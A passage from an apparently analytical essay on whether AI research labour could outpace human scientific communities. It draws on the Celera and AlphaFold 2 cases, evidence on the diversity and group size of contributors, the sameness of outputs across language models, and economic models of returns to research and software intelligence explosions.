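1. The public laboratories first cut the genome into pieces of about 150,000 letters and worked out where each piece belonged. They then broke up each piece, read the fragments and reassembled them.
2. Celera broke up the whole genome at once, read both ends of each fragment and left the entire reassembly to a computer.

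Celera's method saved a lot of mapping but was risky, because human DNA is full of long repeated stretches and a computer can easily attach a fragment to the wrong copy. Venter and his colleagues had used the method on a bacterium in 1995, and James Weber and Gene Myers had proposed it for the human genome in 1997. Myers then joined Celera and led work on its assembly software.

Celera read its human DNA between September 1999 and June 2000, using about 300 new automatic machines from a sister company. The public project sped up too. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding within days of the announcement of Celera's plans in 1998. Public laboratories bought the same machines, brought their deadline forward and concentrated on producing a draft. In about 15 months, their coverage of the genome rose from around 10 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Both sides announced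 drafts at the White House on 26 June 2000 and published them in February 2001.

Celera was therefore years ahead of the public plan of 1998, but not ahead of the actual public project. Its apparent tenfold cost advantage is also misleading, because the public budget covered maps, better machines and the genomes of other organisms. The American institute that led the public work later estimated that the public draft alone had cost about 300 million dollars worldwide.

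Celera's draft also relied on public data. The public laboratories had agreed in 1996 to put new sequences online within 24 hours, so Celera could use them while restricting access to its own. According to the company's 2001 paper in *Science*, Celera had read each letter of the genome an average of 5.1 times. It cut the public data into artificial fragments, which added 2.9 readings and brought the total to 8.

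The extra readings help because random fragments always miss some places. If the fragments fall at random, the share of letters missed is e^(−c), where c is the average number of readings per letter. With 5.1 readings, this is about 0.6 per cent of the genome, or 18 million letters. With 8, it is about 0.03 per cent, or one million. Real fragments don't fall so evenly, and the public data covered some regions better than others, so the true gain was different.

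In 2002 three leaders of the public project, Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, argued that the artificial fragments had helped even more than this. They said the fragments overlapped so regularly that a computer could reassemble the public sequence from them, so Celera's draft did not prove that its method worked on its own. Celera's scientists rejected this. They supported their method with an assembly made from the company's reads alone, but they did not publish it until 2004, after the race had ended.

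Celera may have affected the rate of progress mainly by frightening the public laboratories into working faster. Its secrecy probably slowed some later research. In a 2013 paper, the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had held under its own terms with genes that were in the public domain from the start. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20 to 30 per cent. A company that keeps its results private can stay ahead of the community for a while, but other people can't build on those results.

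### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested how well computer programs can predict it. Every two years, the organisers give out the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Entrants submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the experimental results.

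The usual score, from 0 to 100, is based on how many of the amino acids lie close to their correct positions, averaged over four cut-offs of varying strictness. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as a structure found by experiment. For the hardest proteins, the best group's typical score was around 40 in 2016. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 at the fourteenth contest, CASP14, in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median score over all the proteins in that contest was 92.4.

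AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than the other entrants, around a hundred research groups. Its predicted protein backbones typically differed from the experimental result by 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across.) In the overall ranking, which adds up how far each group scored above the average on each protein, AlphaFold 2 scored 244 and David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second with 91.

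Of the four cases, this one best supports the idea that one team can outpace a community. The field was not neglected, the measure was decades old, and nobody could have seen the answers in advance. The new inputs were also fairly modest. DeepMind's paper has 34 authors, and the final training run took a few weeks on 128 processor cores of Google's specialised AI chips. The company had also paid for years of earlier experiments, but it spent far less than the atomic bomb project did.

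The research community had supplied far more. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. The archive's managers estimate that replacing its contents would cost about 100,000 dollars per structure, or 17 billion dollars for 170,000 structures. The program also relied on public collections of protein sequences from many species. Academic researchers had shown how to use these sequences to infer structure, since two positions in a protein that tend to mutate together are probably in contact once it folds. All entrants in the contest had access to this material, so DeepMind's lead came from better methods, computing power and engineering, but without the archive it would have had almost nothing to train on.

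AlphaFold 2 was trained partly on its own predictions. DeepMind ran an early version on about 350,000 sequences of unknown structure and added the most confident predictions to the training data, which made the final version more accurate. But people designed this procedure, and the program could not keep improving itself.

DeepMind's lead in accuracy shrank within a year. It outlined its approach at the end of 2020, and by July 2021 Baker's group had published RoseTTAFold, which used some of the same ideas and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. DeepMind released its own code the same day. Hanson had listed leaks of this sort among the things that keep one competitor from pulling far ahead. If DeepMind had kept its method secret, its lead would probably have lasted longer.

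AlphaFold involved two speed-ups. First, researchers at DeepMind improved a method for predicting protein structures much faster than other teams did. Although people did this work, it is the speed-up that resembles research by an AI system. The finished program then predicted structures far faster than laboratories could measure them, and by 2022 DeepMind had published more than 200 million predictions.

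### Why the comparisons mislead

| Case | What sped up, and by how much | New inputs | What others had supplied | Time until others caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engelbart's laboratory | Writing, programming and teamwork by computer; nobody knows by how much | Up to 50 staff, a dedicated computer, military funding | Computers, screens, time-sharing | About five years for a computer with a mouse and screen (Xerox's Alto, 1973) |
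| Manhattan Project | Energy per weight of explosive; about 7,000 years of earlier progress | 2 billion dollars, 125,000 people at the peak | Published physics of fission | Four years |
| Celera | A draft of the human genome; years ahead of the 1998 public plan | About 300 million dollars, 300 new machines | Public sequences and earlier tests of the method | None, since both drafts appeared together |
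| AlphaFold 2 | Accuracy of predicted protein shapes; about a third of the next best error | A team of about 30, a few weeks of training, earlier experiments | 170,000 protein structures, sequence databases, academic methods | About eight months for a close rival |

Large jumps are easiest to make on measures that few people have tried to improve. The German gun in AI Impacts' list fired shells 25 miles up to bombard Paris in 1918, when the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, because it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. The German army wanted it to frighten Parisians. Sixteen of the survey's trends measure something other than a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. If an AI system is the first to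 put serious effort into a neglected problem, some of its success will be due to that effort rather than to the system's ability.

It also matters who picks the measure, and when. The 1858 telegraph cable gave a jump of more than 2,000 years in the time it took to send a 140-character message across the Atlantic. But it needed 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was quicker for a text of more than about 1,400 words. A historian who measured the time to send long letters would have found no progress. This is a problem for most of the cases in the survey, because the researchers chose the measures long after the events. It is much less of a problem for AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a contest whose rules others had set.

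Fast progress can also stop when a team has used up what the community had prepared. Nobody built a larger ship than the Great Eastern for about forty years. DeepMind did not enter the next CASP contest, in 2022, where many of the leading groups used modified versions of AlphaFold 2. They improved little on its predictions for single proteins, partly because those were already so good. The contest also included RNA, a related kind of molecule with far fewer structures in the public archive. For RNA, the best groups relied on older methods and human expertise, and they beat the entries that used deep learning, the method behind AlphaFold.

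## Judging what many different contributors add

Different laboratories usually pursue several approaches at once, as the RNA results at CASP showed. Copies of one AI model start with the same knowledge and tendencies, so they may all try the same thing. If much of a research community's progress comes from variety, then judging the copies by the number of researchers whose work they can do will overstate what they can achieve.

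### Chiang's argument about isolation

In his New Yorker essay, Ted Chiang makes an argument about isolation as well as the one about compilers. He imagines an AI equivalent to an average programmer working at a hundred times normal speed, the same AI used in the comparison with Bun. Running it for a year is like locking a person in a room for a century with one programming task. At 1,000 lines a day, that person would write 36.5 million lines of code, but an average programmer might never make the breakthrough needed to build a smarter AI.

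Chiang then considers James Watson and Francis Crick, two exceptional scientists who published the structure of DNA in 1953. They worked for decades afterwards, but other people invented the techniques for reading DNA and copying it cheaply. So AI versions of Watson and Crick, running at a hundred times normal speed, would probably not have matched the world's molecular biologists. In Chiang's view, a person working alone can make a breakthrough but is unlikely to keep making them, and a field does better with many people who draw on each other's work, even if they never collaborate.

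The example somewhat underrates Crick, who helped show in 1961 that cells read the genetic code three letters at a time. It also doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the amount of work done. Two people at a hundred times normal speed do the work of 200, and molecular biology has had many thousands of researchers, so the pair might achieve less simply because they do less work. A fairer test of variety would compare 20,000 molecular biologists with 10,000 copies of Watson and 10,000 copies of Crick. The copies would still need other people's data, just as Watson and Crick relied in 1953 on X-ray measurements by Rosalind Franklin and others in London.

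Chiang makes a similar point about the Manhattan Project, which he says took the combined populations of the United States and Europe. In 2021 he thought a single AI equal to a human was still a long way off, let alone billions of them.

### What copying and sharing change

A project like this needs a large population partly because great physicists are rare. If a laboratory had trained one model as good as a great physicist, it could run a thousand copies. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang, also objects to the comparison with a person in a locked room, because an AI's owner can add computing power and a person can't attach a second brain. The AI therefore need not stay at an average programmer's level for the whole century.

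The AI need not be isolated either. *Until Its Time Comes* accepts that civilisation as a whole improves itself, but points out that the AI systems of 2021 already drew constantly on what people wrote and searched for. The point is stronger for today's language models, which start with a large part of the public written record, whereas the person in the room has only one education. These models lack unpublished know-how and, unless their owner lets them read new papers, anything written after their training.

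One copy of a model can also give another its full working notes along with its results, which a scientist can rarely do. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had people build virtual artefacts on a computer. Groups produced more complex artefacts than individuals did in the same amount of time. Players made more progress when they could see exactly how others had made something than when they had to work it out from the finished object.

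These replies deal well with the shortage of talent and knowledge in Chiang's example, but someone who agrees with Chiang could accept all of them and still doubt that a thousand copies would have a thousand different ideas.

### Toolkits on Pacific islands

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and seafood-gathering tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71.

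The gain from extra people was modest, though. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only 5.5 times as many kinds of tool. A factor of 250 is about eight doublings, so each doubling of the population was associated with roughly 24 per cent more kinds of tool.

Ten societies are a small sample, but *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) found a similar pattern in 40 small-scale societies that produced their own food. Population size accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of tool parts, and the risk of food shortages did not help explain the rest. But *Tool use as adaptation* found that this risk was the better predictor among North American hunter-gatherers. Kline and Boyd argue that such studies of continental peoples are poor tests because they lack data on contact between groups. A small band that often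 meets its neighbours can learn from many people besides its own members.

The theory behind these studies is also disputed. In an influential model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, each young person copies the most skilled member of the older generation, usually with some loss. With more learners, it is more likely that at least one equals or surpasses the expert, so large populations keep skills that small ones lose. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues point out in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that this effect disappears if people learn only from their parents or do whatever is most common. Ethnographic studies suggest that people in small societies learn skills mainly from their parents. Henrich, Kline, Boyd, Derex and others defended the theory in a reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016).

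Henrich's assumption is more realistic for modern research than for a fishing village, since scientists and AI agents can look up the best published method. But even if the assumption holds, the evidence from toolkits is mostly about how many learners there are, not how different they are from one another.

### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Derex and three colleagues varied group size directly in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013). According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and drew an arrowhead or a fishing net on a computer. Derex's team reported that larger groups lost less of what they had learned at the start, improved their tools more often, and were more likely to keep both kinds of tool.

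Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded the opposite, that larger groups had done worse. *Complexity and technological evolution* makes a narrower criticism, that experiments of this kind show people maintaining a complex technology but not making it more complex.

A larger experiment, reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), found no benefit from larger groups. In it, 543 students made paper planes over eight "generations", each studying planes made by the one before. When students saw one earlier plane, the distance flown rose by 1.21 metres over the experiment. When they saw two, it rose by only 0.22 metres, and when they saw four, it fell by 0.23 metres. The larger groups began with more variety and a better best plane, but they didn't build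 on that advantage.

Fay and colleagues suspect that looking at several planes overloaded people's working memory, which can hold about four items. Their students had to look at every plane, but Derex's could choose which tool to study and pick the one with the highest score. An AI model can compare many more designs at once, and ordinary software can rank them, so this disadvantage of having many contributors may hardly affect copies of a model.

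### Why it can help to see less of each other's work

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) kept the number of people the same and varied who could see whose work. They had 144 students play a game in groups of six, mixing three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virtual virus.

1. Players started with six ingredients, which allowed 56 mixtures. Every mixture earned a score, and two of them also gave the player a new ingredient, called A1 in one case and B1 in the other.
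2. Mixtures with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3. Mixtures with B1 could lead to B2 and then B3.
3. To get further, a player had to combine A3 with B3.

In half of the groups, all six players could see each other's mixtures for all 72 turns. The other groups were split into three pairs. Players in these groups saw only their partner's mixtures for the first 36 turns. Individual players then visited other pairs for three turns at a time.

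Of the 12 fully connected groups, six found A3 and four found B3, but none found both. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both, and all seven combined them. If the connections made no difference, such an uneven result would occur less than once in 200 repetitions. Players who could see everyone tended to copy the leader. Once the whole group had made some progress towards A3, starting again towards B3 meant lower scores for a while, so hardly anyone did. The fully connected groups were ahead early on, but they made their best remedy after 35 turns on average.

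Partial isolation didn't guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to take the same path. In the other two, the pairs began on different paths, but players who came into contact with a more successful pair abandoned their own path.

Derex and Boyd designed the game to require both paths for progress, so it can't show how often real technologies work this way. They mention an earlier experiment in which people searched a map for the best spot and could jump anywhere on it. Better-connected groups did better in that experiment because a single lucky jump could get a group out of a poor area.

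Computer models point to similar trade-offs. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025), simulated populations in which everyone could learn from everyone accumulated more culture as they grew, but only logarithmically, with each doubling in size adding about the same amount. More links between simulated people reduced the number of new skills they invented. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* likewise found that well-connected groups developed fewer skills but became better at them.

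*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* gives the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers of central Africa, as a possible real-world example. Their camps occasionally exchange knowledge. They use 32 medicinal plants, and no individual in the study knew all of them.

If an AI laboratory merges every improvement into one shared program that all the copies work on, the copies form a fully connected group. The laboratory could instead separate them into teams that exchange results once a month. Isolation would harm an AI laboratory less than it harms people, because a small human group may lose knowledge when its experts die, while a laboratory can store every version of every program.

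### Small teams and large ones

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans looked for a similar effect in research itself, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. For each one, they checked whether later authors cited it alone or together with the earlier work it drew on. Suppose that of 100 later papers, 60 cite only a certain paper, 20 cite both it and its sources, and 20 cite only the sources. The paper's disruption score is then (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A score near 1 means that the paper has replaced its sources as the place to start, and a negative score suggests that people treat it as a development of those sources.

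Small teams scored higher on average, and much of the difference remained when Wu, Wang and Evans compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes. This suggests that a field needs small independent groups as well as big projects. But Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that longer reference lists distort the score. In their analysis, the relationship between team size and the score was very small and reversed for teams of eight or more. Perhaps the safest conclusion is that a field can't rely on large teams to replace small ones.

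A laboratory with 1,000 copies of an AI system could organise them into 300 small teams. The more the teams' ideas differed, the more independent they would be.

### How similar copies are

A language model often gives very similar answers when it is given the same request repeatedly. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang, Yuanjun Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers to each open-ended request from each model, using settings that allow random variation. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, nearly all the metaphors compared time to either a river or a weaver.

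Using models from different companies seems to restore less variety than one might hope. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave standard creativity tests to people and to a range of models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. Models also tend to share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, choosing wrong answers at random would produce a match a third of the time.

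Metaphors and test questions differ greatly from research, but an experiment with research ideas also found heavy repetition. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language processing, with instructions to avoid ideas it had already given. Only about 200 per topic remained after near-duplicates were removed. Newer models may repeat themselves less, especially agents that run experiments and have different results to work from.

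When copies of a model divide up a large amount of material, it may not matter much that they think alike. In the enzyme search, for example, the copies of Claude looked at different candidates. Thinking alike matters more when copies check one another. Most of the faults that the reviewing copies missed in Bun's Rust code were in lines that look the same in Zig, which could easily mislead both the writer and the reviewers. Human reviewers might have missed these faults too, but nobody tested this.

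### What the overlap costs

A small calculation shows how much similarity can matter when progress depends on the best idea. Suppose the quality of each idea is a random draw from a normal distribution, or bell curve. Quality is measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, and the average idea scores 0. The best of 1,000 independent ideas will score about 3.24 on average.

Now suppose that the ideas come from 1,000 copies that share some of their strengths and weaknesses on any given problem. A fraction *s* of the variance (the standard deviation squared) is common to all of them, and the rest differs from copy to copy. Each idea's quality is then

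√*s* × (a shared draw) + √(1 − *s*) × (the copy's own draw).

The shared draw raises or lowers every copy's idea by the same amount, and over many problems it averages out to zero. The expected best of the 1,000 is therefore √(1 − *s*) × 3.24.

| Share of variance in common | Expected best of 1,000 copies | Number of independent draws with the same expected best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 1,000 |
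| 10 per cent | 3.08 | about 570 |
| 50 per cent | 2.29 | about 55 |
| 90 per cent | 1.03 | about 4 |

If half the variance is shared, 1,000 copies are worth only about 55 independent contributors by this measure. The owner would need roughly 250,000 copies to match 1,000 independent contributors. This overlap is one source of the parallelisation penalty, and buying more copies is an expensive way to overcome it.

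In the same calculation, the copies are 0.95 standard deviations behind at 50 per cent, so they come out slightly ahead if their average idea is one standard deviation better than the average human idea. Human researchers aren't fully independent either, since they read the same textbooks, apply to the same funders and follow the same fashions. The comparison therefore depends on how much each group's ideas overlap and how good its average idea is.

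Nobody has reliable figures for either. The similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* measure meaning, and two ideas with similar meanings can differ greatly in value. As for the average, expert reviewers who didn't know the source rated Claude's research ideas as more novel than ideas written by human specialists. But in a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea. Ratings of the AI's ideas then fell more than ratings of the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared. Both studies used a model now far out of date, so today's copies could well have a better average.

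### The range of topics in science

The research community's work could also become more similar, because more and more of its members use the same few models. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI, taken as a whole, covered a range of topics about 4.6 per cent narrower, and citations suggested that scientists engaged with one another 22 per cent less. Evans, who worked on the study of team sizes, also worked on this one.

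A likely reason is that AI works best where data is already plentiful, so scientists who adopt it move towards the same data-rich topics. Protein structure, with its large public archive, is an example. But most of the papers used older kinds of machine learning, and scientists who choose AI may differ from the others in ways that affect which topics they study. A 4.6 per cent narrowing is also small compared with a threefold difference in output per person, although the extra papers are less useful if many of them address the same questions.

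Brand looked for a more recent change by comparing each of about 380,000 paper abstracts from 2015 to 2025 with the 25 most similar abstracts from the previous month. Abstracts grew gradually more alike over the whole period. The only sudden change was in language processing, where similarity rose as soon as ChatGPT appeared. Brand suspects that researchers in that field had switched to studying language models. The timing supports this, because a new tool would take longer to change how people do research.

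Brand also found that established authors have put their names on more papers each year since 2022. Most of this increase comes from larger teams, and output per author is almost flat if credit for each paper is divided among its co-authors. The growth in team size may have little to do with AI, but it is a move away from the small teams that Wu, Wang and Evans associate with disruptive work.

### Ways to restore variety

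One easy way to get more varied answers from a model is to change the prompt. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models list several possible answers with a probability for each, instead of giving only one. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch had GPT-4 invent products for college students. When instructed to work through the task in steps, it produced ideas nearly as varied as those from groups of people. So some of the sameness comes from how people prompt the models, which can produce more alternatives than they usually do.

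Mixing different models has given less encouraging results. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared combining answers from several models with combining repeated answers from the best one. Using only the best model usually worked better, by 6.6 percentage points on one instruction-following test, because the weaker models lowered the average quality. But the tasks had fairly conventional answers, so variety helped less than it would in research.

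A laboratory can also keep its copies apart, as Derex and Boyd did with their pairs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) describes FunSearch, Google DeepMind's forerunner of AlphaEvolve, which divides its programs into separate "islands". New programs on each island build only on earlier ones from the same island. Every few hours, the system clears the worst-performing half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from one of the others. FunSearch found new solutions to a combinatorics problem with this arrangement, but this doesn't show how much the islands contributed.

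The most thorough remedy would be to train many models on different material and let each specialise, as scientists do. This would give up some of the advantage of copying, since the laboratory would have to pay to train every model, and the specialists would need time to understand one another's results. A laboratory could test whether the variety is worth the extra money and time by giving the same hard research problem and the same budget to three groups: 100 copies of one model, 100 copies divided among ten differently trained models, and a mix of copies and people. The problem would have to be unsolved, because the models may have read the answers to solved ones.

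## Calculating progress from added AI research labour

Copies of an AI that think alike contribute less than the same number of independent researchers, but a laboratory can run many of them. How fast they would improve a technology depends on how much progress extra thinking produces and how much extra thinking that progress makes possible. Yudkowsky treats this as an investment problem and asks what return an AI gets when it uses its thinking to improve AI.

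### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, releasing more neutrons that can split more atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is 0.9, a thousand neutrons lead to 900 more, then 810, and the reaction dies out after about 10,000 in all. If k is above 1, the reaction keeps growing. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

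The time each round takes matters as much as k. About 0.6 per cent of the reactor's neutrons came out late. Without them k would have been just under 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the other neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. The corresponding delay in AI is Ord's generation time, the wait between one improved system and the next. Yudkowsky offers the reactor only as an illustration, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent.

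For AI, k could be far below 1. In many computing problems, each equal step in performance takes several times more computing power than the last, so performance rises only with the logarithm of the work. A million units of work would then give a performance of 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, and reinvesting those 13.8 units would raise performance by only about 0.00001. Yudkowsky counters that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken for the step before. He admits that this is greatly oversimplified, and natural selection is a poor guide to what a laboratory could do.

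### The economists' model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a formula for how research produces growth, which others have since applied to single technologies. Cunningham and colleagues give it for AI as

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

- A is the level of the technology. For AI software, it could be how many times less computing power today's methods need than those of some starting year.
- dA/dt is how much A rises in a short time, divided by that time.
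- L is the amount of research labour at work.
- λ (lambda) sets the parallelisation penalty. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, it multiplies the rate by only 1.41, the square root of 2. Overlap among copies is one reason for λ to be below 1.
- β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the technology improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing by the same percentage each year forever. If β is 1, they add a constant amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

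When the technology level A doubles, A^(−β) shrinks by a factor of 2^β. To keep the growth rate steady, L^λ has to grow by the same factor, so labour L has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. Each doubling of the technology requires 1.41 times the labour if r is 2, and four times the labour if r is 0.5.

Now suppose AI does all the research, and the technology it improves is AI software. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies, so labour doubles whenever A does. If r is above 1, that is more than enough to keep growth steady, so progress speeds up. If r is below 1, it isn't enough, and progress slows down. The formula gives the same result, because when L is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β.

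Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, shows this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so a second AI researcher can run on the same computers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

| | Papers for the first three doublings | Researchers at work | Months per doubling | Implied r |
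|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Progress speeds up | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the lower row, all the later doublings would happen within eight months if nothing else intervened, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about computing speed.

This feedback works only for technologies that supply research labour. Better compilers, for example, hardly increase the number of copies a laboratory can run, so copies that work on compilers can speed up progress but won't start a self-sustaining acceleration.

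### Estimates of r

Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about 4.2 times over roughly four decades, while chip density doubled about 21 times, which makes r about 5. So r can be far above 1 even when each improvement takes more and more researchers. For the American economy as a whole, however, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies an r of only 0.32.

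*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) made estimates for five kinds of software. It measured research effort in computer chess by the number of tests that Stockfish's volunteers ran each day, and in the other four by the number of people publishing papers.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range with 90 per cent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
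| Linear programming (planning problems) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Only the last range lies entirely above 1. For every field except chess, the estimate combines a single figure for progress over several years with broad prior assumptions. Even with good data, dividing one growth rate by another can give a misleading estimate. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its testing by 23 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate of 0.83. This shortcut works only when efficiency and testing have both been growing steadily.

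Erdil and colleagues also found a problem with the figure for the whole economy. The number of researchers and the productivity of the economy rose so closely together from 1948 to 2014 that the 67 years of data are only about as useful as three years for separating λ from β. The data can't even rule out that the researchers had no effect. Bloom and colleagues' conclusion may still be right, but it depends on assuming that research labour drives productivity.

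For AI software, Forethought starts from the computer vision estimate of r, 1.4. It raises this because other improvements, such as better prompting, multiply the gains from more efficient training, and because new abilities count as well as efficiency. Each might double r, so Forethought guesses a value between 1 and 4. It then lowers the range to 0.5–2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast, and the scenario holds it fixed. Both adjustments are informed guesses, and the final range includes 1.

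Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes 32 times as good in ten months before progress becomes slow. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, and the same five take about ten weeks. Another Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also allows for how far software is from its ultimate limits, because r must fall towards zero as software approaches them.

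### What a thousand times the labour would buy

Suppose a technology has been doubling every year and AI suddenly multiplies the research labour by 1,000. If λ is 0.5, progress at first becomes about 32 (√1,000) times as fast. If λ is 0.39, as Erdil and colleagues estimate for Stockfish, it becomes only 15 times as fast.

The formula assumes that the extra labour can help with every part of the work. If some parts can't be sped up, the computer designer Gene Amdahl's law gives the overall gain. Take a project of 100 days in which 10 days go on something that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a machine. Speeding up the other 90 days by a factor of 32 cuts them to 2.8. The project now takes 12.8 days, so it is about 7.8 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work becomes N times as fast, the speed-up is

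1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

Even with infinite labour, the project would take 10 days, so the speed-up could never exceed tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to algorithms with two necessary steps. If each step uses half of the computing power and AI improves only one, the algorithm can become at most twice as efficient. They expect this to produce growth spurts, in which AI progress speeds up for a while and then stalls.

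The rate also falls as the technology improves. The next table sets β to 0.5, so r is 1, and keeps research labour at 1,000 times its old level. It shows percentage growth rates as multiples of the old rate.

| Level of technology | Rate if AI can speed up everything | Time taken | Rate if a tenth can't be sped up | Time taken | Time at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | – | 7.8 | – | – |
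| 4 | 16 | 1 month | 3.9 | 4 months | 2 years |
| 16 | 7.9 | 3 months | 1.9 | 13 months | 4 years |
| 60 | 4.1 | 7 months | 1.0 | 2.5 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.8 years | 0.25 | 11 years | 10 years |

With the fixed tenth, the AI system is far ahead for most of a decade, but the community reaches a thousandfold improvement first. This comparison favours the community, because when r is 1, doubling a technology every year requires doubling the research labour every year, and hardly any field could do so for ten years. The AI system starts with as much labour as the community would have at the end.

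If the technology is AI software, research labour can keep growing along with A. With r at 1 and no bottleneck, the rate of progress would then stay at 32. By the time the software was 16 times as good, the rate would have risen to 63 if β were 0.25, making r 2, or fallen to 7.9 if β were 1. But if a tenth of the research can't be sped up, research can never run more than 10 times as fast. Progress then eventually slows down whatever r is, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

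A bottleneck might shrink as AI learns to do more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: the same computers supply more AI research labour, and fewer tasks are left that only people can do. If those tasks began as a tenth of the work and each doubling of the technology cut their share by about 30 per cent, the ceiling would rise from 10 to 14 after one doubling and to 20 after two. Progress could keep accelerating if the share fell fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

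### Computing power for experiments

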